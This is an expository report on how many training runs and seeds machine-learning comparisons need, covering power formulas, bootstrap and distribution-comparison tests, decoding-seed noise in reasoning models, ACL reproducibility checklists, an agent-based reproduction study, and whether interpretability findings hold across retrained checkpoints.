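Besides the right ranking, researchers usually want a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, so if the true gap is $d$, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

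With $n$ runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To be significant it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, so

$$d = (1.96+0.84)\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

The table applies both formulas to settings from earlier in the report, with $s$ and $d$ in points.

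| Setting | $s$ | True gap $d$ | Wrong ranking with one run each | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large on RTE, original recipe | 6.9 | 2 | 42% | 187 |
| BERT-large on RTE, corrected and trained longer | 2.7 | 2 | 30% | 29 |
| Qwen with LoRA, Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 2 | 37% | 76 |
| BERT-large on SST | 0.28 | 0.5 | 10% | 5 |

The number of runs needed to establish a gap between two methods quadruples if the gap halves or the spread across runs doubles. Correcting the optimizer and training longer reduce the spread on RTE, so they save far more computation there than any choice of statistical test. On SST, five runs per method are about enough to establish a half-point gap on the validation set, though a gap that small is within the test-sampling error.

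*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers according to a reward. Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. The 5-point standard deviation comes from one practitioner's experiments on one or a few GPUs and may not hold elsewhere. Verma also warns against using the variation between successive checkpoints of a single run, or the error bar from a finite test set, in the formula, because neither measures the variance between seeds.

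Researchers can also reduce the spread instead of adding runs. Verma found that training with the base model's weights stored in a 4-bit format had about a third of the standard deviation of training in 16-bit format, which cut the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. Verma had earlier claimed, from a single seed, that the 4-bit format did not reduce quality, but withdrew the claim after applying the formula to past results.

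Repeating the evaluation takes less compute than repeating the training, but it often helps less. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculated how many seeds it would take to detect a 5-point difference between two kinds of game-playing network, neither a transformer. Evaluating each trained network three times instead of once lowered the number only from 43 to 36. These figures imply that evaluation noise made up about a quarter of the variance, so even with unlimited evaluations, the comparison would still need roughly 33 seeds.

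Pairing the runs can reduce the number further. If the paired scores have correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes $n \approx 15.7\,(1-\rho)(s/d)^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of pairs needed. However, scores from runs that share a seed may still be uncorrelated.

### Showing that two methods perform equally well

Papers also claim that a method performs "on par" with one that needs more compute, often because two or three runs of each showed no significant difference. With so few runs, a significance test could miss even a large gap. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the methods differ by at least a margin $\delta$, which the researcher fixes in advance. The researcher concludes that the methods are equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

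Showing that two methods perform equally well to within a margin $\delta$ takes at least as many runs as detecting a difference of $\delta$. If the methods are exactly equal and scores have standard deviation $s$ across runs, the normal approximation gives about $17(s/\delta)^2$ runs per method for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. On RTE with the original recipe and a margin of 2 points, that is about 204 runs of each method.

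Knopov and Shvai reanalysed an earlier comparison of two ways to train a type of image model. The comparison used AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of two classes. The methods had scored within 0.006 of each other over two runs each, but an equivalence test had failed to show that they differed by less than 0.01. Knopov and Shvai calculated that two runs per method gave the test only about a 3% chance of passing, and that the experiment would have needed about 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

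### Where the normal approximation fails

The formulas are inaccurate when some runs diverge. Suppose that methods A and B each fail in a fifth of their runs, scoring 53% when they do, and otherwise always score 70% and 72% respectively. Method B is better by 1.6 points on average. With one run each, A scores higher only if B fails and A doesn't, which happens in $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 16%, of cases. They tie in the 4% of cases where both fail. The normal formula gives A about a 44% chance of scoring higher, because it treats the spread caused by a few failures as if it affected every run.

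When some runs fail, reporting the failure rate and comparing the successful runs separately is more informative. But comparing failure rates takes many runs, because each run counts only as a success or a failure. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that learned a task at all would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference would take 369.

The formulas also assume that $s$ is known, but a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. The three Greek runs gave an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for $s$, so detecting a 2-point gap could take anywhere from 21 to about 3,000 runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, estimated its standard deviations from six runs and describes the resulting seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude. One of those counts was 94, which the paper considers more seeds than anyone will train.

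Significance tests have to allow for this uncertainty by using Student's t-distribution instead of the normal distribution. For the average of three runs, the multiplier in a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, as in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which compared four transformer designs with three seeds each. The correction also matters in the SST example, where five runs per method give about 70% power with a t-test and reaching 80% takes six or seven runs.

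A researcher who doesn't know $s$ can estimate it with a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running about ten seeds, then calculating how many more are needed. Even ten runs leave the standard deviation uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the required number of runs could be anywhere from half to more than three times the calculated number. In Knopov and Shvai's experiments, using a cautious upper bound for the pilot's variance instead of the estimate itself made ending up with too few runs much less common. Their simulations support their own, more refined formula when each method has at least about five runs.

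### Resampling runs and test items together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed a bootstrap that accounts for variation from both the seed and the test sample. They pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and released all the models. Until then, most researchers had used a single published checkpoint, so a finding about BERT could have been peculiar to that checkpoint rather than a result of how BERT is trained.

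Their Multi-Bootstrap takes in a table of results with one row for each run and one column for each test item. Each cell holds the run's result on that item, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program does the following:

1. It draws rows at random with replacement, as many as the table has.
2. It draws columns in the same way.
3. It averages the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet.
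4. It repeats this, for example 1,000 times, and uses the spread of the averages as the error of the overall score.

To compare two methods, the program computes the difference between their averages in each resample, using the same columns for both. It also uses the same rows if the runs are paired, meaning that each run of method B started from the same pretrained checkpoint as a run of method A. Otherwise it draws rows separately for each method. The p-value for an improvement is the share of resamples in which the difference has the wrong sign.

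Sellam and colleagues tested the procedure on gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their bias score is the correlation between a model's gender preference for each of 60 occupations and the share of men and women in those jobs. To reduce it, they continued training the 25 existing BERT models on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, which lowered the average score from 0.423 to 0.261. Individual scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards, but the paired comparison still gave a p-value of 0.001.

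Twenty-five new models pretrained on the altered text from the start averaged 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the continued models.

| What the program resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Only the seeds | 0.005 |
| Only the occupations | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear improvement. The 25 seeds averaged out the seed effect fairly well, but 60 occupations were too few to show that the gain would hold for other occupations.

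The method assumes many independent runs and many independent test items, but it doesn't require normally distributed scores. Sellam and colleagues proved that it works for scores that are averages over items and expect it to work for many other measures. The unpaired version also assumes that the two methods' seed effects are uncorrelated.

The same calculation can use fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model as its rows, though the conclusion then applies only to that model. But the bootstrap can't compensate for having too few runs. With three runs, one resample in nine repeats a single run three times, and the estimated seed variance is on average a third too small.

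### Comparing whole distributions

Before transformers became standard, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) showed in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* that single scores were unreliable. They evaluated 50,000 LSTM networks on five tasks that involve labelling the words of a sentence. For two then-recent systems that find names in text, the choice of seed changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about one point, enough to make the same system look state-of-the-art or mediocre. They proposed running each method several times and comparing the distributions of scores.

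The distributions often overlap, so the comparison needs a rule for deciding which method is better. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart proposed one, called almost stochastic order, in *Deep Dominance* (2019). *deep-significance* (2022), which describes a software package for it, explains the idea in terms of quantiles. Let $F^{-1}(t)$ be the score below which a share $t$ of method A's runs fall, and $G^{-1}(t)$ the same for method B. Method A is better in the strict sense if $F^{-1}(t) \ge G^{-1}(t)$ for every $t$, which means its worst runs score at least as high as B's worst, its median run at least as high as B's median, and so on.

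As *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes, this condition is too strict to be practical. Almost stochastic order measures how badly the two distributions violate it:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_{V}\big(F^{-1}(t)-G^{-1}(t)\big)^2dt}{\int_0^1\big(F^{-1}(t)-G^{-1}(t)\big)^2dt}$$

where $V$ is the set of values of $t$ at which method A is behind. The ratio is 0 if method A is ahead everywhere and 1 if it is behind everywhere. The test takes in one list of scores per method, calculates $\varepsilon$, and uses a bootstrap to find an upper bound that allows for the limited number of runs. If the bound is below a threshold, which can be at most 0.5, the researcher concludes that method A is better.

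In the earlier example of the steadier method C and the more variable method D, method C scores higher except in the top 31% of each distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.17. With enough runs, the test would therefore favour method C, even though method D's best scores are higher.

Almost stochastic order doesn't assume normally distributed scores, so it can handle failed runs, but it needs enough independent runs to estimate the whole distribution. If all the scores come from one test set, it doesn't account for the test-sampling error they share. The result also depends on the threshold. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that it is hard to find one threshold that ranks many methods consistently, and proposes comparing each method's violations against all the others instead.

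### Decoding seeds in reasoning models

Language models that write out their reasoning usually choose each token partly at random, so the same checkpoint can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. This random choice has its own seed, the decoding seed, and adds another term to the score. If $w$ is the variance from decoding and the researcher averages over $K$ sets of answers, the variance of one checkpoint's score is roughly

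$$\sigma_g^2 + \frac{w}{K} + v_g$$

More decoding seeds shrink only the middle term.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published reasoning models under uniform conditions. One of their benchmarks, AIME'24, has only 30 mathematics problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They averaged scores over ten decoding seeds on the smallest benchmarks and chose decoding settings to suit each model. Several of the models were trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill.

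| Model | AIME'24 score | Standard deviation over decoding seeds |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7 | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 6.6 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on some benchmarks, but in the retest none of their three models was significantly better than the starting model. Open-RS2 scored 2.6 points above the starting model, with a standard error of about 2.9 points, while DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points was more than three times its standard error. Among the models trained from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks.

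Factors other than decoding luck may also help explain why the gains shrank. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the type of hardware could change a model's AIME'24 score by up to 8 points, and that prompts and limits on answer length also affected scores. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions gave large gains that carried over to newer problems, and that reinforcement learning clearly improved several models that hadn't already learned from such solutions.

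All of these seeds are decoding seeds, and each method is represented by one released checkpoint. The retest therefore shows that the DeepScaleR checkpoint is better than R1-Distill, but not how often the same training would succeed again. Another training run of the Open-RS recipe might also have produced a better model. Answering either question would take new training runs.

### Measuring the null instead of calculating it

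The formulas above apply to average scores. Some papers use more complicated statistics, such as the number of problems a model newly learns to solve, and it is hard to calculate how large these would be by chance. A researcher can instead measure them when there is no real effect, which gives a measured null like the spread Kirouane and Petrocheilos found when they changed only the seed.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems and tested whether it learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. By a published definition, training has "expanded" the model's abilities on a problem if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. To measure how often this result appears without training, Xu and colleagues applied the definition to an untrained copy of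 the model, evaluated twice. The copy appeared to expand its abilities on 7 (28%) of the 25 problems it hadn't solved the first time.

If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts. A second set of 128 attempts has a 47% chance of including at least one success, even though the model is the same.

All seven apparent gains rested on one lucky answer. Requiring two correct answers reduced the false rate to zero in that one comparison, but the rate was 5.8% across the 110 ordered comparisons among the experiment's 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model. One form of self-training had scored 4.8%, which would have looked like a small real gain against a null of zero. When Xu and colleagues calculated the null from fewer evaluations, four were too few for a stable estimate, and it took nine to stay within two percentage points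 of the full result.

Testing an untrained copy measures only evaluation noise, so Xu and colleagues also repeated some of the training with three seeds. The changes below are in points of accuracy on 60 AIME problems.

| Training data | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own solutions that agree with its majority answer | +3.3 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Solutions from a stronger model | +13.0 | +14.7 | +15.8 |

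A single run of the first method could have suggested that it helps or that it hurts. On another set of problems, its accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Pooling individual problems from two of the seeds in that experiment would have given a p-value of 0.0076 for the difference between this method and another self-training method. Xu and colleagues decline to use that p-value because two models provide only two observations of how training varies, however many problems they answer.

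### When one run is enough

If the number of runs is 1, the sample-size formula requires a gap of about four standard deviations. The stronger teacher in Xu and colleagues' experiment had an average lead of 13.7 points, well above this threshold, as neither method's standard deviation exceeded 2.4. On MNLI, where $s$ is about 0.2 points for BERT-base, the 0.8-point gap between methods A and B would be large enough. On RTE with the original recipe, the gap would have to be 27 points.

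A related threshold is $2.77s$ ($= 1.96\sqrt2\,s$). Two runs of the same method differ by more than this only 5% of the time, so the seed can easily explain a smaller gap between two single runs. But a single run isn't enough to estimate $s$, and borrowing it from another experiment is risky. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the threshold for one measure of unequal performance fell from 0.77 in a 460-hour version of an experiment to 0.28 in a 960-hour version, and the number of seeds needed fell from five to one.

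The number of runs needed depends as much on the claim as on the size of the gap. One run is enough to show that a method can produce a certain behaviour, though not how often. It is also enough for a claim about a particular checkpoint, such as whether a released model is accurate enough for a given use. The error in the checkpoint's measured accuracy then comes only from the choice of test questions and any randomness in the answers, so a bootstrap over test items is appropriate.

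Verma accepts single runs for measurements such as processing speed, when repeated measurements within the run vary little, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or any claim that a method is stable. The spread within a run is useful for measurements like speed because they hardly depend on how training went. It can't bound the seed effect in a comparison of training methods, for the same reason that a bootstrap over questions can't.

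### Repeating only part of a table

Repeating every run may take too much compute when a paper covers many models and tasks. A common compromise is to run each cell of the main table once and repeat a few representative cells. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, which tests DASA, a method that replaces ordinary training text with synthetic inputs that people can't read. The main table covers six models, six tasks and three amounts of data. They ran six of its cells three times each, and acknowledge that three runs are too few to establish statistical significance.

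In three of the six cells, the repeats reversed the order of DASA and ordinary text.

| Cell | DASA, one run | Text, one run | DASA, mean of three | Text, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.16 | 93.93 | 93.78 | 93.93 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.81 | 80.89 | 81.15 | 80.89 |
| Qwen3-14B, MBPP (programming) | 67.2 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 66.8 |

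The differences were all below half a point, so these reversals are unsurprising. They suggest that the direction of many similar gaps elsewhere in the main table is unreliable. The averages for ordinary text are also identical to the single-run scores in all six repeated cells, which would be very unlikely if they came from three new runs. It therefore isn't clear how much of the baseline's variation the repeats captured.

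A table of single runs can support an overall claim even if no single cell could. With the most data, DASA beat GRADMM, an older method for making synthetic training data, in 35 of 36 cells and had the higher average in all six cells with repeated runs. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent result if the cells were independent. But if each fine-tuned model was scored on all six tasks, the 36 cells would contain only six independent comparisons.

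The repeated cells are most useful for estimating $s$. With three runs of one cell, the interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. Pooling six such cells narrows it to between 0.7 and 1.7 times, if the true spread is similar in all of them. The researcher can then check every gap in the main table against $2.77s$. A pooled estimate works poorly across very different tasks, since the spread for BERT was 25 times larger on RTE than on SST.

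*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* repeated its designs only at a small scale, because retraining at every scale would have taken too much compute. Its results for larger models assume that the spread between runs doesn't grow with model size, but BERT-large was less stable than BERT-base. A researcher who can repeat only a few experiments should choose them before seeing the scores, and should include small datasets and the comparisons on which the main claim depends.

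## What conference checklists ask and whether papers comply

The large machine-learning and language-processing conferences require authors to fill in a checklist about how they ran their experiments. Authors mostly have to state what they did, rather than meet a standard such as repeated runs or equal tuning, so a paper with one run per method can pass.

### The wording of the ACL checklist

ACL Rolling Review handles peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including EMNLP and NAACL. Its Responsible NLP Research checklist covers ethics, social impact and reproducibility. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, reprint the checklist's 23 questions, four of which concern the details of computational experiments.

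| Item | What the authors say they reported | What a YES leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Number of parameters, total computing budget, hardware | How the authors split the budget between methods |
| C2 | The set-up, "including hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values" | Whether the baselines got the same search |
| C3 | Summary statistics such as error bars, and whether a score is a maximum, a mean "or just a single run" | How many runs there were and what varied between them |
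| C4 | Implementation and settings of existing software packages | Which seeds the authors used |

The checklist does not contain the word "seed", and no item asks directly for the number of runs or the number of settings tried. C3 joins two questions with an "and" but provides only one box to tick. On a strict reading, authors who ran everything once and say so satisfy the second question but not the first.

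Authors can also answer NO. According to Jinnath and Zhao, authors must give the relevant section of the paper for a YES, and an explanation or the missing information for a NO. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) warns that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection (rejection without a full review). However, the checklist does not set a minimum number of runs.

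The invented paper on methods A and B could meet these requirements with two added sentences, one stating that each score comes from a single run with seed 42, and another that method B's learning rate was the best of 12 while method A's came from an earlier paper. Readers could then see that the 0.8-point gap might come from the seed or the tuning, but the disclosure wouldn't make the gap any less uncertain.

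### From the 2019 and 2020 checklists to the present one

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and Pineau and colleagues later evaluated it. The checklist was partly modelled on one that the journal *Nature* uses for the life sciences, according to Magnusson, Smith and Dodge's *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023). Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed a checklist for language processing in *Show Your Work*, which also introduced expected validation performance, and EMNLP adopted that checklist in 2020. In December 2021, ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* announced a single checklist to replace separate ones for ethics and reproducibility, "intended to inform and educate". According to NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, it drew largely on three earlier checklists: the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, one by Rogers,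 Baldwin and Leins on the responsible use of data, and the one built from *Show Your Work*.

The 2020 checklist was more specific about tuning than the current one. It had separate items for the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of search trials, the method of choosing values, the best configuration and the validation score corresponding to each test result. Another item covered expected validation performance or a similar measure of how scores depend on the number of trials. EMNLP 2021 and NAACL 2021 also asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The current checklist covers the whole search in one question, C2, so authors can answer YES without giving the tuning budget.

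The wording of a checklist item can strongly affect the answers. For EMNLP 2021, the organisers replaced the item on expected validation performance with one that accepted any summary statistics, such as a mean or error bars. Magnusson and colleagues report that the share of YES answers differed by 27.3 percentage points between EMNLP 2021 and the earlier conference that used the old item. The new item was much easier to satisfy, so the difference is probably weak evidence of any change in how researchers ran their experiments.

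### A fuller standard

Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022) propose stricter rules in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*. At a minimum, they expect papers to report the mean and standard deviation over several runs, along with a significance test or Bayesian analysis and a reason for choosing it. For tuning, they expect papers to report the hyperparameters searched for each model, the ranges, the number of trials, the search procedure and the final settings. Reporting the number of trials would at least reveal the invented paper's imbalance of 12 tuning trials to one.

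They don't fix a number of runs. Researchers should instead adapt it to the variance they observe, for example with a bootstrap power analysis:

1. Take the scores from the runs so far and make a copy with a constant added, say one point.
2. Resample both sets many times and test each pair of resamples for a significant difference.
3. If the test seldom detects the added point, collect more runs.

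The procedure doesn't assume normally distributed scores, but like any analysis of a small pilot, it can miss failures. If a fifth of runs fail, the first three will all succeed about half the time. The resamples will then contain no failures, and the estimate of how many runs are needed will be too low.

Ulmer and colleagues also ask authors to publish their evaluation scripts and each model's predictions, and recommend publishing the trained models. With predictions from every run, another researcher can recompute the error bars, or resample runs and test items together, without training any models.

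### What authors answer

EMNLP 2025 published the completed checklists with its papers, and Jinnath and Zhao examined 1,809 from the main conference and 1,405 from Findings, a companion collection for other accepted papers. Authors answered YES to questions about experiments much more often than to questions about risks or human annotators. Jinnath and Zhao linked the answers to the sections that authors cited, but they had not yet checked whether those sections contain the information, so the counts don't show whether the papers comply.

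Other signs suggest that many authors filled in the form quickly. In 281 of the main-conference checklists (15.5%), authors answered NO to a general question and then YES to a follow-up that only makes sense after a YES. The paper's abstract puts such contradictions at 6%, without explaining the difference. For 50 papers (2.8%), the contradiction was in the experiments section, where authors said they had run no computational experiments and then said they had reported details of them.

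Jinnath and Zhao also classify 44.9% of the explanations for a NO in the main conference as inadequate, because they were empty or had at most ten words. The experiments section had the fewest of these. They acknowledge that word count is a crude test. "We ran each method once because of cost" has only eight words but gives nearly all the information C3 is meant to elicit.

### Whether the checklist changed anything

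Magnusson and colleagues studied the checklist's first years, using the 10,405 anonymous responses from EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021 that remained after they removed 3,250 withdrawn or desk-rejected submissions. Of the answers, 62.7% were YES. Only five items got a YES from fewer than half of the submissions. Two of those were the number of hyperparameter search trials and the summary statistics of the results, which a reader needs to judge a small gap between two methods.

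Part of the shortfall comes from authors who answered "not applicable", which they did for every hyperparameter question in 22.0% of submissions. Some explained in comments that they had trained no models or had taken their hyperparameters from earlier work. Readers would want to know when settings come from earlier work, because this can leave a baseline untuned. Fixed learning rates were still common in the audit of 64 LoRA papers.

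The study's best-known result is that submissions with more YES answers were more likely to be accepted. A straight line fitted to the acceptance rate at each number of YES answers gave an $r^2$ of 0.53. This overstates how closely the number of YES answers tracks acceptance for individual papers, because averaging over all submissions with the same number removes most of the variation between them. When answers were considered one at a time, submissions with a YES had an acceptance rate only 0.9 points above average, and those with a NO were 0.7 points below.

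This correlation doesn't show that the checklist improved papers, or that reporting more helped them get accepted. Every author had to fill in the checklist, so there was no comparison group. Careful research groups may report more and do better work, with or without a checklist. The NeurIPS 2019 data point in the other direction. For all but one of the items about empirical results, papers marked YES had a lower acceptance rate than average, and papers marked "not applicable" had a higher one. The mix of papers may explain this, for example if theoretical papers did well, but it could then also explain part of the ACL result.

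Submissions that answered YES to every item also broke the pattern, with acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average. They made up between 4.5% and 7.3% of submissions at each conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get through the form.

A before-and-after comparison would be more direct evidence of an effect. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues had checked 50 EMNLP 2018 papers by hand, before the checklist existed. Accepted papers from the later conferences reported eight of ten items more often than those 50 did, but the later figures are the authors' own claims. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when counting only submissions where at least one reviewer confirmed it. If ACL authors overstated by the same proportion, the 45.9% who claimed to link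 to code would drop to about 33%. The 2018 sample is also small, so a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reporting may also have been improving for other reasons.

Reporting rates changed little after the checklist was introduced. Apart from items whose wording or answer options had changed, no rate differed by more than 6.6 percentage points between the four conferences. Most reviewers at NAACL and ACL 2021 found the checklist somewhat useful (59.9%) or very useful (17.0%). This is a reasonable argument for keeping it, since it helps reviewers find information, but weaker evidence that authors now do more runs.

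### Attempts to reproduce published results

Repeating a paper's experiments is a more demanding check than reading its checklist. Belz, Thomson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that they could not assess the reproducibility of earlier human evaluations in language processing, in which people rate a system's output, because information was missing, authors did not respond and the experiments had flaws. Human ratings add sources of variation that fine-tuning runs don't have, but missing information is a problem for both. Jinnath and Zhao report that some of the same researchers surveyed 149 colleagues in 2022 and 2024 and found that attitudes to reproducibility were slowly improving.

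In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce experiments that involve no human raters. These agents are language models that can run commands, write code and use GPUs on their own. The researchers chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and set in advance one result to reproduce from each, how closely it had to match, and a computing budget. Four agents then each tried every paper once. A separate language model graded the logs and outputs, and it agreed fairly well with human graders on which results had been reproduced.

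| What the authors released | Best agent | All four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% | 23% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% | 22% |
| No code | 15% | 10% |

These rates don't estimate how many NeurIPS papers are sound. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent's main error was writing its own implementation of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and stronger agents might well have done better. Raff, a human researcher, had earlier reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code, though he chose different papers and had no such budget.

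Salunkhe and colleagues could take the computing time for the chosen experiment directly from only 20 of the 100 papers, and had to estimate it for the rest. For seven papers, the released configuration or model description gave a different setting from the one in the paper, so a researcher repeating the experiment would have to guess which setting produced the published score.

### How RECLAIM grades a single run

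The grading scale runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as reproduced. For a result that varies by chance, a 10 requires the agent to fix the seed or average over runs. One unseeded run that lands within the tolerance gets a 9. Since a 9 still counts as reproduced, an attempt can pass on one lucky run, or fail on an unlucky one even if it was faithful.

The extra point for a fixed seed is only for repeatability, because a seeded run is still a single sample, like the unseeded run that scored 9. Averaging over several runs gives better evidence about the method but earns the same 10 as a single run with seed 42.

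How often would a perfect reproduction fail? Suppose that the original authors and the agent each ran the same correct method once, that scores have standard deviation $s$ over seeds, and that the agent has to come within $t$ of the published score. The chance of success is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{s\sqrt2}\right)-1$$

If the tolerance equals one standard deviation, $s$, and both scores come from single runs, a perfect reproduction has a 52% chance of passing. If the published score were the best of five runs, the chance would drop to roughly 40%, because that score would be partly luck. This is a good reason for C3's question about whether a number is a maximum, a mean or a single run. A tolerance of $2.77s$ would raise the chance to 95% for two single runs, but $s$ can't be estimated from a paper that reports only one run.

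In RECLAIM, 76 attempts followed the paper faithfully but produced results outside the tolerance, slightly more than the 73 that succeeded. In these cases, Salunkhe and colleagues say they cannot separate the agents' errors from variation due to seeds and hardware. Some of the published scores may also have come from lucky runs.

### The cost of repeated runs

The main objection to stricter rules is that requiring repeated runs favours well-funded groups. Ulmer and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe a stark tension between the hardware that modern methods need and the average researcher's budget, and note that repeating large experiments adds to their environmental impact. The checklist data may reflect the same tension. Magnusson and colleagues statistically analysed which answers went together and found a pattern in which submissions that reported running time and hardware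 tended not to report summary statistics. They suggest that these were long experiments that were too expensive to repeat, although the pattern explained only 9.2% of the variation in answers.

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues ran each combination of agent and paper once. The 396 attempts that started cost $4,835, so five attempts per combination would have cost about $24,000. The researchers described the rates as point estimates, declined to rank agents with similar results and published the logs of the runs. A group with little money can do the same so that readers at least know which differences to ignore.

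Repeated runs take less compute with smaller models. For each RECLAIM paper, Salunkhe and colleagues picked the configuration that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. They observe that papers usually lead with their largest model, though a smaller experiment can often establish the same point. However, the effect or the spread may change with model size, as the spread did between BERT-base and BERT-large. Ten runs of a small model therefore support a claim about small models, and a single run of the large model can then show whether its result is at least compatible with that claim.

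Researchers can also use the same number of runs to make fewer comparisons, with more runs for each. Suppose a group can do 40 runs, and that every true gap it wants to study is as large as the standard deviation over seeds. With one run per method, it can make 20 comparisons, and the worse method will score higher in about five of them. With ten runs per method, it can make only two comparisons, but in each the worse method has a 1.3% chance of getting the higher average score. Many papers would lose little by moving most of their tables to an appendix, labelled as single runs, and using several runs per method for the one or two comparisons reported in the abstract.

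Groups can share the cost of baselines if authors release the score of every run. With $n_A$ runs of the baseline and $n_B$ of the new method, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}}$$

With five runs each of the baseline and method B, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is $0.63s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs, assumed equal for both methods. If another group has already published 25 runs of the baseline, five new runs of method B reduce this to $0.49s$, which would otherwise take eight or nine runs of each method. This works only if both groups use the same data, test set and software, and if the published baseline was properly tuned. A published mean is less useful without the individual scores, because readers can't see whether any runs failed.

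A rule requiring ten seeds for every paper would exclude many groups, so the objection to it is strong, but the ACL checklist has no such rule. The objection is much weaker against asking authors to claim only what their runs support. A single run is equally uncertain whether the lab is small or large, and it cannot establish a gap smaller than the variation between seeds.

Reviewers have some influence over whether authors accept this trade. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that extra detail often gives reviewers more to criticise without raising the chance of acceptance, and that conferences still reward the highest score. They discuss a proposal to split review into two stages, with reviewers judging the question and method before seeing any results. A group could then have a modest plan approved, such as five seeds on two datasets, and publish whatever it found. Ulmer and colleagues warn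 that a slower process might disadvantage junior researchers.

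## Whether explanations survive retraining the model

An explanation of a fine-tuned model describes one checkpoint, just as a test score does. Retraining with another seed produces a different checkpoint, and the explanation may not fit it even if the score stays the same. A researcher can check this by retraining the model and applying the same interpretability method again.

### Three scopes of claim

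Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a transformer once to classify film reviews. She finds an attention head that links "not" to the word after it, and removing the head makes the model misjudge phrases like "not good". She could use this result to make claims of very different scope:

- The checkpoint she examined uses this head to handle negation.
- Fine-tuning this pretrained model on these reviews produces such a head.
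- Transformers in general handle negation with such a head.

Her experiment supports the claim about the checkpoint. Anyone with the weights can repeat the test, and other seeds don't matter because the claim is only about this checkpoint. This may be enough for a company that uses the checkpoint to make decisions, although it will have to check again after retraining.

The claim about fine-tuning covers every run that the same recipe could produce. If a share $p$ of those runs develop the head, the chance that $n$ independent runs all have it is $p^n$. Finding the head in every run therefore rules out, at the 95% level, only values of $p$ below

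$$0.05^{1/n}$$

This bound is 5% for one run, 55% for five and 74% for ten, so a single checkpoint with the head is compatible with a recipe that produces it in one run out of ten. McCoy and colleagues found this kind of variation between runs of one recipe when they studied the word-overlap shortcut in BERT.

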